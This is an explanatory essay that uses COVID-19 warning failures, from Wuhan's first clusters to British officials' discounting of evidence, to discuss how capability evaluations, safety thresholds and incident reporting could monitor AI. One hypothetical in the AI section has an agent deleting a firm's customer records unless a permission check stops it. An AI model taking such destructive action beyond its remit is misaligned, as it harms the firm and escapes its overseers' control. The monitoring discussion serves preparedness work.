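# What the COVID-19 warning failures teach about monitoring AI capabilities and incidents

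## What does an early-warning system do, for disease and for AI?

An early-warning system detects signs of a coming harm, checks them, raises an alert and prompts a response while there is still time. Public health has run such systems for decades. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) traces the global system at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, back to 1997. That system was running in December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan, China, began to see patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia, but the disease, COVID-19, still became a pandemic. Governments and companies are now building comparable systems for artificial intelligence (AI) to notice early when a model has become capable of something dangerous, or when a system already in use has gone wrong.

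### From signal to action

Epidemiologists use the word *signal* for an unverified observation that may point to a coming harm. WHO's *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), a manual for health staff working amid wars, disasters and displacement, describes how to handle signals. Someone close to the source first discards duplicates and irrelevant reports. In the manual's example, a health worker reports three deaths in one village, and the supervisor discards the report because he or she knows a car accident caused them. Staff then try to verify the remaining signals, ideally within 24 hours, by phoning or visiting the person who reported each one and looking for independent sources. A verified signal is called an *event*. Within a further 48 hours, a district team assesses the risk by asking what the hazard is, how many people have had contact with it and how well the area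 could cope. If the event calls for intervention, it becomes an *alert* and staff respond.

The manual treats the decision to respond as part of the risk assessment. That works when the response is sending a team to vaccinate a village. When the response is closing schools or borders, the decision belongs to a minister who took no part in the assessment, so it makes more sense to count it as a separate step. The chain then runs from signal to verification, risk assessment, alert, decision and action.

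Hamblion and colleagues, who work at WHO, describe a typical case. An analyst in Geneva finds a news article about unexpected deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of a country. She suspects cholera, but cholera does not usually occur there and the death rate looks too high. After talking to WHO's cholera experts, she passes the report to WHO's office in the country, which confirms it with the health ministry the next day. A fuller risk assessment takes another two or three days. WHO then informs other governments through a closed website and, as the numbers keep rising, the public.

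Very few signals lead to a verified event. In the week of 10 to 16 August 2026, WHO screened 627,661 raw signals from news, social media and other sources, according to its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). Twenty merited detailed assessment, and two new events passed verification.

The total delay is the sum of the delays at each link. Suppose one country takes 2 days to detect an outbreak, 1 to verify it, 2 to assess it, 20 to decide what to do and 5 to act, for a total of 30 days. A neighbour that takes 10 days to detect the same outbreak but only 2 to decide, with the other steps unchanged, responds in 20 days despite its weaker surveillance.

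The slowest step in detecting an outbreak can differ from one outbreak to the next. WHO has compared the three known outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. In Uganda in 2007, the first alarm came on 2 August, but investigators reached no conclusion. A second alarm followed in November, after 20 deaths, and laboratories identified the virus 119 days after the first alarm. In the two later outbreaks, both in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, laboratories confirmed the virus much faster, and the longer delay came before anyone raised the alarm. In 2012, confirmation took 14 days, but the virus had already spread for at least 35 days before the alarm. In 2026, confirmation took 10 days, even though the first test looked for a different species of Ebola virus and came back negative. The alarm came on 5 May, and genetic analysis suggests that the virus had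 been circulating since early or mid-March.

A warning system can fail often even when each of its steps usually works. In *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) measured 1,435 health events in Thailand against an international target, which is to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the authorities within 1 more day, and complete the early response within another 7. Thai officials met the target for detection in 85% of events, for notification in 73% and for response in 83%. They met all three in only 50%, about the rate expected if each step failed independently. For the most dangerous diseases, where Thai law demands a report within 3 hours and an investigation within 12, notification was on time in 95% of events and response in 99%, but detection in only 71%. A legal deadline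 can speed up notification and response, but it does little to speed up detection because it only affects people who already know about the outbreak.

### Two ways of watching for disease

Health agencies look for outbreaks in two ways. *Indicator-based surveillance* means counting cases of known diseases at regular intervals and comparing the count with a threshold set beforehand. For example, a clinic in a refugee camp might report its number of patients with acute jaundice every week. If it saw 3, 4 and 5 in the past three weeks, a count of 8, twice the average, generates a signal under one of WHO's suggested rules. For measles or cholera, a single case is enough. A clinic with no cases still has to report zero, so that headquarters can tell a week without cases from a missing report.

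*Event-based surveillance* means scanning news, rumours and informal reports for anything unusual. For example, a village representative might text that three adults have fallen too ill to walk within one week, all with similar symptoms. She can report this without knowing what they have. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention point out in *Event-based Surveillance* that such a report may arrive before the sick have seen a doctor, whereas an indicator-based report comes after the visit and sometimes waits for laboratory results.

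When a disease is new, nobody has yet defined what counts as a case or knows what level is normal, so the first evidence will almost always reach the authorities as a report of something unusual. But the more loosely the authorities describe what people should report, the more of those reports turn out to be false alarms.

Hospitals and clinics supply most of the data, and laboratories identify the cause of illness. National health agencies collect and verify the reports, investigate outbreaks and advise the government. Each country also has an office that WHO can reach at any hour under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which require 196 states to assess serious outbreaks and notify WHO of them. WHO also scans for outbreaks itself, asks governments to confirm what it finds, assesses the risk and tells other countries. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of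 international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the IHR. WHO's *Alert and response* describes the mandate as detecting and assessing risks, helping countries respond and sharing information. Governments still decide on quarantines, tests and travel rules.

The people who see the danger first can rarely act on it themselves. The political scientist Erik Dahl, writing in Just Security, separates general warnings, such as the yearly reminders to the US Congress that a pandemic might come, from specific warnings about an actual threat as it arises. He thinks general warnings rarely move leaders who have more immediate problems, and even a specific warning has no value until it reaches someone willing to listen and act.

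### Misses, false alarms and speed

*Sensitivity* is the share of real harms that a system detects. If ten outbreaks occur in a year and the system warns of eight, its sensitivity is 80%. A *false alarm* is a warning of harm that doesn't occur. If the same system issued 40 warnings that year, 32 were false alarms. Its managers could lower the threshold for issuing a warning and perhaps catch all ten outbreaks, but the system might then issue 200 warnings, 190 of them false.

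How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm a missed threat would do. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO's manual, health teams received 195,601 signals over two years, about 280 a day, and investigated each new one. They treated 30,728 as suspected cases in need of isolation and testing, of which 804 were confirmed or probable Ebola, or about one in 38. That ratio seems reasonable for a disease that one missed patient can carry to the next town, but only if the health service has enough staff to sustain the work. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* warns that false alarms can quickly overwhelm surveillance teams, and that responses to real threats are often slow because verification takes time.

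How fast a response must be depends on the *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If 10 people are ill and the number doubles every 3 days, 320 are ill after 15 days. The *response time* is the total time needed to detect, verify, decide and put protective measures in place. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) listed 1,094 confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for late June. By 16 August there were 5,021, so confirmed cases had doubled about every 25 days. During a 15-day response, the longest the international target allows, an outbreak growing at that rate would become about 1.5 times as large, compared with 32 times as large if it doubled every 3 days.

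Doubling times also change. By 11 November the Congolese count had reached 11,197, so the average doubling time since August was about 75 days. Because laboratories there could not test everyone, the confirmed count partly depends on how much testing was done.

### The AI counterparts

People began comparing AI with early 2020 because of this kind of growth. In January and February of that year, case counts in most countries seemed small enough to ignore, but in some they were growing so fast that ignoring them was a serious mistake. Some observers of AI thought they saw a similar pattern as each generation of models overtook the last. Policy researchers had borrowed from public health before then. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) drew on pandemic planning, among other fields, to examine how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency.

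The closest AI equivalent to counting cases is the *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. For example, testers might count how many practice computer networks a *frontier model* (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) can break into. Some tests instead measure what people can do with a model's help. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what people could already do with other tools.

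As with jaundice, testers decide in advance what to measure and at what level to worry. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the vocabulary of disease warning too. Its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The company commits to running "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach such a level before the next round of tests.

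To set that threshold, testers need a trend as well as a score. If the dangerous level is 80 tasks out of 100, and past models have gained about 10 tasks between rounds of tests, the alert has to go off at 70 or lower, and below 70 if progress speeds up. Like case counts, evaluations miss whatever nobody thought to test. In the same 2025 assessment, Google DeepMind received half marks for risk monitoring because its framework tracked capabilities and no other indicators of risk.

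Reports of things going wrong fill part of that gap. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its intended limits. A *near miss* is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) deletes a firm's customer records, and a near miss if a permission check stops the command. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that only some official definitions of an incident include harm that never materialised.

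Several organisations already collect such reports, much as WHO scans the news. According to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers incidents and hazards from the world's media in near real time. The AI Incident Database relies on contributions from the public and accepts alleged harms and near-harms. It held 5,499 reports on 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both depend on somebody outside the company finding out about an incident, and a near miss that a permission check stops will probably never reach the press.

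Aviation deals with this by requiring investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) presents this as a precedent for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because overly broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot. The Forum's members have a stake in the question because those duties would fall on them, but disease surveillance teams have the same worry about noise.

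For AI, the response to a warning depends mostly on frameworks in which companies state what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. These frameworks combine a *threshold*, the level of a measure or the strength of evidence at which a warning requires a response, with a *trigger*, a rule fixed in advance that says who does what once a model crosses the threshold. For example, if the threshold is that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the trigger might be that the head of security restricts access to the model and nobody releases it until the safeguards pass a test. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that such if-then rules are attractive because nobody has to predict when the dangerous capability will arrive, which experts have been bad at. It adds that without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure to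 keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint.

Under a voluntary framework, a single company may run the tests, judge the risk, decide what to do and act. That could make the chain from test to action very short, but it also means that no one else has to hear the warning. A government that does hear it may have no response ready. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a mechanism for receiving reports does not provide the capacity to act on them. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. They recommended written plans for specific AI emergencies, with triggers for activating them and regular drills.

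## Which signals of COVID-19 were visible by January 2020, and which proved predictive?

By the afternoon of 31 December 2019, anyone who followed Chinese news could learn that 27 people in Wuhan had an unexplained pneumonia and that seven of them were seriously ill. Whether the outbreak would keep growing depended largely on whether people could infect each other. If all 27 had caught the disease from animals at the same market, closing the market would probably end the outbreak, but if they were infecting each other, cases would keep rising even with the market shut. Each signal can therefore be judged by how likely it would have been if people could catch the disease only from animals. A signal that was just as likely in that case could show that something was wrong, but it couldn't predict a pandemic.

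### Doctors and laboratories in Wuhan

On 26 December Zhang Jixian, who ran respiratory medicine at a provincial hospital in Wuhan, noticed abnormal lung scans in a married couple and then in their son. The next day the hospital reported the family and one other patient to the district's disease-control centre. She later recalled that three relatives were unlikely to catch the same disease at once "unless it is an infectious disease", according to the US Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China*. The cluster suggested that people were infecting each other, because a disease that spreads within households produces such clusters more often than one that people catch only from animals. It wasn't proof, since all three might have caught the disease at the same place.

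A family had prompted the first report in an earlier outbreak too. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses Between Novel Coronavirus Disease 2019* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares Wuhan with Shanghai in 2013, when doctors there saw the first patients with H7N9 bird flu. A Shanghai emergency doctor realised that two of his pneumonia patients were parent and child, and the hospital phoned the disease-control centre in the middle of the night. That was day 6, counting from the first patient's admission. For COVID-19, the paper gives 20 days, from 8 December to the report of 27 December.

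The 20-day figure is uncertain because it assumes that the first known patient was already in hospital on 8 December, the day Chinese authorities gave for the start of that patient's symptoms. It also places the patient in a different hospital from Zhang Jixian's, which took one day to make its report. The 20 days therefore measure how long it took anyone in a city of 11 million to notice a pattern among scattered patients, in a season when pneumonia is common.

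Wuhan took 12 days to identify the cause and Shanghai took 31, according to the same paper. On 24 December, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent fluid from a patient's lungs to a genomics company, Vision Medicals, which phoned on 27 December to say that the patient had a new coronavirus. A second company, BGI Genomics, finished sequencing a sample from another hospital by 29 December. (The Congressional Research Service also gives 26 December as the completion date, but that is the day the hospital sent the sample.) Someone at BGI later told the Chinese news organisation Caixin that the company had missed the significance of its result because it did not know that several people were ill. On 30 December a third company wrongly reported SARS, a related coronavirus that infected 8,096 people and killed 774 in 2002 and 2003.

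A genome sequence identifies a virus and shows which known viruses it resembles. The new virus was a close relative of SARS, which had spread between people, so it might do so too, but nobody could tell from the genome alone whether it did. The sequence became most useful for forecasting after a team in Shanghai published the first one on 11 January, 15 days after the call from Vision Medicals, because laboratories in other countries could then check whether a sick traveller had the same virus.

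On 27 December, one hospital in Wuhan had a family cluster, and a laboratory had told another hospital there that a patient had a new coronavirus. Together, these two facts would have made a much stronger warning than either alone. The chronology contains no sign that anyone connected them that day.

### The alerts of 30 and 31 December

On the afternoon and evening of 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The first linked the cases to the Huanan seafood market and ordered hospitals to count similar patients from the previous week. Each notice leaked within 12 minutes. Meanwhile, doctors including Li Wenliang were sharing the mistaken SARS result, for which the police later reprimanded Li. The GDELT Project's *What did early Chinese language reporting of COVID-19 describe it as* found that early news articles quoted a screenshot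 circulated that night, which described a confirmed coronavirus pneumonia. The next morning, the news organisation Yicai phoned the commission's hotline, confirmed that the notices were real and published a story.

Systems outside China picked this up within hours. PBS's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans* recounts that HealthMap, an automated scanner at Boston Children's Hospital, rated its own alert 3 out of 5 for seriousness, and that its researchers took days to recognise the alert's importance. ProMED, a network of volunteer experts, was a little slower but much more informative. Its deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, had received an email about a Chinese forum post four hours before HealthMap's alert and had put a team to work on it. ProMED's resulting post, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), requested information. The moderator, who had worked on SARS reports, found the social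 media activity "very reminiscent" of the first SARS rumours, and asked whether laboratories had tested for influenza and legionnaires' disease and what contacts the patients had in common.

Canada's government runs a scanner called the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN). A health official told members of parliament that the country's health agency learned of the outbreak through GPHIN at 10:30 p.m. on 30 December and put it in the next morning's daily report (testimony published by openparliament.ca). According to the Public Health Agency of Canada (2021), the chief public health officer told the provinces about the outbreak on 2 January.

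The earliest claim comes from Dataminr, a company that monitors social media for paying clients. Its *Continuous Coverage of COVID 19* (2023) puts its first detection at 9:11 a.m. US Eastern time on 30 December. The Jordan Times' *Artificial intelligence may be pandemic lifesaver... one day* reports that the evidence was eyewitness accounts from hospitals, pictures of workers disinfecting the market and a doctor's warning. Dataminr reported the detection time itself, but it is plausible because the first notice had leaked almost seven hours earlier.

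Accounts conflict on whether BlueDot, a Toronto company that scans news with AI, was the first to warn of the outbreak. The University of Toronto's *U of T infectious disease expert's AI firm now part of Canada's COVID-19 arsenal* says it was. BlueDot's founder, Kamran Khan, was more modest, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that the software picked up a Chinese article on the morning of 31 December. He must have meant the morning in Toronto. The article gave a figure of 27 patients, according to NOW Toronto's *Toronto Trailblazers 2020* (2020), and a report with that figure in FluTrackers' *China original 2019-nCoV news thread* (2019), a volunteer log, is timed just after noon in China. Toronto and Boston share a time zone, and ProMED posted at 11:59 p.m. on 30 December, so anything BlueDot found on the 31st came after both ProMED and HealthMap. It still came six days before the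 first travel notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Converted to Wuhan time, the sequence looks like this:

| Time in Wuhan | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Dec, 3:10 p.m. | First notice to hospitals | Congressional Research Service |
| 30 Dec, 6:50 p.m. | Second notice | Congressional Research Service |
| 30 Dec, 10:11 p.m. | Dataminr's detection | Dataminr |
| 31 Dec, 10:16 a.m. | Yicai's story | Congressional Research Service |
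| 31 Dec, 11:30 a.m. | GPHIN's detection | openparliament.ca |
| 31 Dec, 12:12 p.m. | HealthMap's alert | PBS |
| 31 Dec, 12:59 p.m. | ProMED's post | Congressional Research Service |
| 31 Dec, 1:38 p.m. | Wuhan's first public statement | Congressional Research Service |
| 31 Dec, after 1 p.m. | BlueDot's detection | Khan |

WHO's own scanner, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), gathers articles from more than 13,000 sources, according to *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. But WHO's head of emergencies, Michael Ryan, said that headquarters learned of the outbreak from ProMED. WHO, the Canadian government and BlueDot all take in ProMED's reports. Nearly everything in the table goes back to the same leaks, so five of these alerts provided about as much evidence as one.

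*Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared when ProMED, HealthMap and PADI-web, a French system built for animal diseases, each found their first relevant item in December 2019. It dates ProMED's detection to 30 December, one day before Wuhan's announcement, and the other two to the day of the announcement. It credits ProMED's network of local experts for the earlier detection. But the one-day lead is a product of time zones. ProMED's post has a US time stamp and quotes Chinese articles dated 31 December. It appeared 39 minutes before the announcement and 47 minutes after HealthMap's alert.

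The same study's analysis of vocabulary is more useful. It counted the words used for the disease in 275 relevant articles that PADI-web had collected between 31 December and 26 January. Up to 8 January, 58% were terms for pneumonia or respiratory illness and 29% were words such as "mysterious" and "unexplained". After officials confirmed spread between people on 20 January, the second group fell to 6%. PADI-web found 125 of the articles through searches for particular animal diseases, often because a journalist had compared the outbreak with bird flu or mentioned that tests had excluded it. The study suggests adding words such as "mysterious" to the searches. That should help with the next unnamed disease, though it will also bring in many irrelevant articles.

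A Canadian official quoted by openparliament.ca said that an outside panel had found no opportunity for GPHIN to detect the outbreak earlier. For *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* (2020), Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues searched Chinese-language news from October 2019 on. They found 11 reports of pneumonia cases before 31 December, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. One item dated 26 December had a headline about a suspected novel coronavirus, but its link no longer worked. They suspect censorship. Hospitals had evidence of the outbreak several days before it appeared in the news, and a faster scanner would have saved hours at most.

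Scanning can gain far more time when local reports appear well before official ones. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how South Korea's disease agency used EIOS to screen 99,945 articles over five months of 2023. The agency picked out 425 events, including eight that it identified an average of 20 days before WHO listed them.

Clark Freifeld, a computer scientist who works with HealthMap, told reporters that when a respiratory illness is unidentified, it is hard to tell whether the situation is serious. None of the alerts of 30 and 31 December contained enough evidence to tell. The 27 patients, most of whom had worked at one market, would have looked much the same whether the disease was spreading between people or each patient had caught it from an animal.

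### Evidence that people were infecting each other

The best evidence that the disease spread between people came from infections among hospital staff. Medical workers in Wuhan began falling ill with their patients' symptoms in December. A man who had brain surgery at Wuhan Union Hospital on 7 January infected 14 medical workers, which would have been almost impossible if the disease came only from market animals. But officials disclosed no staff infections until 20 January, and until then maintained that they had no clear evidence of spread between people.

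Early patients with no link to the market were also evidence that the virus was spreading between people. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), an international review of the response, cites two studies that traced only 55% to 66% of early confirmed cases to the market. The panel concludes that people were very likely infecting each other in December. A second, undiscovered animal source could account for some of the remaining patients, so this evidence is a little weaker than the evidence from infected staff. It also reached the public late, because both studies were published afterwards.

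By mid-January, outsiders had hints that the disease could spread between people. News reports of 31 December mentioned that hospitals had isolated the patients, and Taiwan's health authorities later said this wording alone suggested a contagious disease. On 13 January, a Chinese official told visiting experts from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao that limited transmission between people "cannot be excluded". One of the Taiwanese visitors took that as confirmation. The next day, a WHO expert said limited spread had occurred, mainly within families.

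Wuhan's official count, however, did not show a growing outbreak. The city reported 59 cases on 5 January, revised the number to 41 on 11 January and kept it there until the 16th. Forecasts in an established surveillance system are usually based on case counts, and anyone who extrapolated from Wuhan's would have expected the outbreak to end.

On 13 January Thailand confirmed that a woman who had flown in from Wuhan five days earlier had the virus. Japan reported a case on 15 January, and Thailand soon found a second. Neither the first patient in Thailand nor the one in Japan had been to the Huanan market.

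BlueDot had more or less predicted these destinations. On 8 January its team submitted a paper that ranked cities by the number of air passengers arriving from Wuhan, and the busiest routes led to Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong. The ranking was a good forecast of where cases would appear if infected people were travelling, but it did not estimate whether there would be many cases. Christidis and Christodoulou (2020), in *The Predictive Capacity of Air Travel Patterns*, used a similar method and identified the countries at high risk from infected travellers. But the method rated countries with few passengers from Hubei, Wuhan's province, as low risk, and undetected cases limited what it could show about later spread.

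### How three travellers implied 1,700 cases

On 17 January, in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London used the three infected travellers found abroad to estimate the size of the outbreak. They reasoned that only a small share of infected people would fly abroad before doctors found them, so three such cases meant there had to be many more in Wuhan.

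The calculation needs four numbers. About 3,301 passengers a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people, so on any given day a person had a chance of about 1 in 5,756 of being one of them. The authors assumed that 10 days passed between infection and detection: 5 or 6 until symptoms appeared, and another 4 or 5 until a hospital identified the case. The chance that an infected person would travel and be found abroad was therefore

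p = (3,301 / 19,000,000) × 10 ≈ 0.001737, or about 1 in 576.

The fourth figure is the number of travellers, three. Dividing 3 by 0.001737 gives about 1,727. The published estimate of 1,723 is that result minus the three travellers, rounded down, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 427 to 4,471. The official count in Wuhan was 41, or 44 with the three abroad.

Three cases abroad were enough to cast doubt on the official count, because even that many would have been very unlikely if the count had been right. With 44 infected people and the same assumptions, the chance of at least one turning up abroad is about 7%, of at least two about 1 in 370, and of at least three about 1 in 15,000. The group had made the same point a day earlier, on 16 January, when two infected travellers were known. Imai and colleagues estimated 1,149 cases then, and noted that the official count of 41 would have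 fallen just within the confidence interval if there had been one infected traveller instead of two.

Most of the inputs were uncertain, and the paper gives estimates for several alternatives. The estimate fell to 996 if the airport served only the city's own 11 million people, and rose to 2,155 if detection took 8 days. The passenger figure came from 2018 data, adjusted with 2016 data to remove the New Year rush. The incubation period was a guess based on SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease. The true number was higher if infected residents came home before anyone noticed their symptoms, and lower if wealthier people were more likely to catch the virus or if some patients had travelled to seek treatment. None of the alternatives tested brought the estimate close to 41. Even with two travellers and the smaller population, the lower end of the interval was 109.

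The estimate covered only people ill enough to need hospital care, so it left out mild infections. It measured the size of the outbreak and, as the paper noted, didn't directly show how the virus spread. The paper concluded that self-sustaining transmission between people "should not be ruled out". This was cautious, because a single market could hardly have made 1,700 people seriously ill, especially one that the authorities had closed on 1 January.

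Over the next five days, the official count rose toward the first estimate. Chinese authorities had reported 440 cases by 22 January, ten times as many as when the estimate came out, and the number of cases detected abroad had risen to seven, according to Imperial College London's *Update case estimates COVID-19*. The group's second report, also called *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), put the total at 4,000, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. It warned readers not to infer that the outbreak had doubled within the week, because there were not yet enough exported cases to estimate a growth rate. The method could still distinguish a large outbreak from a small one.

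### Signals that people found afterwards

Researchers have since proposed several signals that might have revealed the outbreak earlier. They already knew what had happened, where and roughly when, which makes it much easier to find a rise in old data that looks like a warning. A fair test would also count how often similar rises appear in years or cities with no new disease.

Internet searches are the clearest example of a signal that followed the news. Dai, Wang and Samy (2020), in *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19*, found that searches for "SARS" on Baidu, China's largest search engine, reached 297,864 on 31 December, including 53,887 from Wuhan. People were looking up something they had read about: news of the outbreak broke that day, and searches fell the next. Dai, Wang and Samy acknowledge that media coverage can drive such peaks.

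The paper also reports an unusual rise in influenza-like illness across China in November and December 2019, and suggests that some of it may have been COVID-19, though it may also have been influenza. The methods section says the influenza data end in May 2019, so the source of the November and December figures is unclear. Stored samples are better evidence. A study cited in the paper tested 640 throat swabs taken in Wuhan between October and 21 January from patients with flu-like symptoms. Nine contained the new virus, which suggested that it was spreading in the community in early January. Running that test at the time would have given health officials a very good signal, but they would have needed the virus's genetic sequence first.

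Kpozehouen and colleagues mention a stored wastewater sample from Spain, taken in March 2019, that tested positive, which would put the virus in Europe nine months before the first known patients in Wuhan. A single positive sample, with no wave of pneumonia in the following months, is much easier to explain as contamination or a false positive. Regular wastewater testing can track a known virus, but in December 2019 nobody had a test for this one.

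In June 2020, researchers in Boston argued that satellite images of fuller hospital car parks in Wuhan showed unusual illness from late summer 2019. The images can at best show that more people drove to hospital. Critics pointed out that the number of visible cars depends on the angle of the photograph and the shadows of nearby buildings, and that the study had no comparison with other cities. A health minister would be unlikely to act on this evidence alone.

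Kpozehouen and colleagues also found a newspaper report that a helicopter brought a patient with severe unexplained pneumonia to Wuhan in November, and they recommend investigating the case. It is a reasonable lead on the origin of the virus, but it was useless as a warning because severe pneumonia of unknown cause is not that rare.

A retrospective study from Indonesia offers stronger evidence. Thamtono, Moa and MacIntyre (2021), in *Using open-source intelligence to identify early signals of COVID-19 in Indonesia*, counted news reports of unexplained pneumonia and found a rise from late January 2020, weeks before the country confirmed its first cases on 2 March. Thirty of the 304 reported cases came before that date. By late January, health officials knew what to look for, so any in Indonesia who saw the reports would have had good reason to start testing.

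### What could people outside Wuhan have forecast?

On 1 January, a well-informed outsider could have said that Wuhan had a serious outbreak, possibly of something like SARS. That justified preparing tests, asking China for details and watching travellers, all of which take little money or effort. Forecasting a pandemic would have been unjustified, since most clusters of unexplained pneumonia never become one. The genome sequence published on 11 January identified the virus but didn't show how well it spread.

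By 17 January the evidence supported a much stronger forecast. Infected travellers who had never visited the market, together with the Imperial estimate, made it very unlikely that the outbreak was confined to the market. Family clusters and infections among hospital staff would have supported the same conclusion weeks earlier, but outsiders depended on Chinese officials to disclose them. Thai and Japanese laboratories could confirm infections in travellers without permission from Wuhan, so the first strong evidence of the outbreak's size came from abroad.

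## Why did officials discount the signals?

China confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people, but the British and American governments did not ask their whole populations to keep apart until 16 March. Officials' reasons for discounting the evidence changed over time, and some that were sensible in early January were hard to defend by late February. Much of the documentary evidence comes from Britain, where a public inquiry chaired by a former judge, Heather Hallett, has published officials' emails, briefings and minutes.

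### Suppression in Wuhan

After SARS, China told its doctors to report any pneumonia they could not explain. A case qualified if the patient had a fever of at least 38°C, signs of pneumonia on a scan, a blood count typical of a viral infection, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. The reports were meant to go into a national online system, so that officials in Beijing would see them even if a local government did not want to share them. According to a New York Times investigation of March 2020, Wuhan's hospitals instead deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out of the system. Officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak from the notices that leaked on 30 December.

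*Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan*, by the Chinese scientists Li, Guan and colleagues (2020), reports instead that hospitals found the first four cases through this mechanism. Both accounts may be true if doctors recognised the pattern and phoned the district office but nobody entered the cases in the national system.

The system had been weak for years. Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013) examined its records back to 2004 and found that doctors underused it and reported inconsistently. The case definition also slowed reporting, because doctors had to wait days for antibiotics to fail. Some of the delay in December would probably have happened even if officials had been honest.

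Silencing doctors is harder to excuse. On 1 January Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they reprimanded Li Wenliang. In their defence, the SARS result that Li had shared was wrong, and a false report of SARS could cause a panic. But on 28 January China's highest court published a commentary arguing that people would have been better protected if they had believed the rumour and started wearing masks. The police withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of COVID-19.

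Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state television on 27 January that a local government could release such information only with authorisation from above. If so, much of the responsibility lies in Beijing, and the Congressional Research Service found little sign in the public record that China's top leaders gave containment a high priority before 20 January. Hubei province launched its emergency response 14 days after the national authorities confirmed the new virus. Zhang and colleagues report that Shanghai took 4 days to do the same in its 2013 bird flu outbreak, though the dates they list give only 2. They suggest that one reason for the difference was that COVID-19 looked less dangerous, since its first death came 32 days after the first case, compared with 7 days for bird flu.

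The reprimands gave every doctor in Wuhan a reason to keep quiet about infected colleagues, and those infections were the best evidence that the disease was contagious. They could not hide the outbreak itself, because the notices had already leaked. Suppression is among the best documented causes. It largely excuses what foreign governments believed in the first half of January, but it can't explain anything they did in February.

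### How "no evidence" came to mean "no"

On 7 January Public Health England, then the country's public health agency, circulated a briefing that reported "no evidence of significant human to human transmission, including no infections of healthcare workers" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). The same sentence appears in a mid-January paper for government advisers (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). British officials had no way of checking it and were passing on what WHO had heard from China, where medical staff had been falling ill since December.

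A report of "no evidence" should reassure officials more when evidence would be more likely to turn up if the danger were real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new disease spreads between people. If local doctors are testing every contact and publishing what they find, there might be a 90% chance that the official would have heard about any such spread by now. Hearing nothing should then lower the official's estimate to about 9%. If doctors are testing few people and the police are punishing those who talk, the chance of hearing might be only 20%, and hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 44%.

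Some officials were aware of the problem. Public health specialists from the four nations of the UK met on 10 January to discuss how to classify the disease. They noted that WHO had reported no significant spread between people but cautioned that it was still early, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Notes from the extra-ordinary meeting of the 4 nations HCID definition* (2024). By 16 January Britain had listed the disease as a high consequence infectious disease, which meant that hospitals would isolate any patient with it. Doctors were therefore preparing for contagion while briefings continued to describe the disease as not known to be contagious.

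Other officials waited for proof that the virus was spreading between people. Van Tam and Whitty's *Wuhan latest* (2023) is an email exchange of 9 January 2020 between England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van Tam, and his superior, Chris Whitty. Whitty agreed that the response so far was proportionate "unless we start to see human to human transmission". He guessed that the virus was more likely to spread in its animal host. This was a fair reading of the precedents, since the bird flu of 2013 had passed from animals to people many times but from person to person only occasionally. Whitty's condition was weak because China controlled most of the evidence that could satisfy it.

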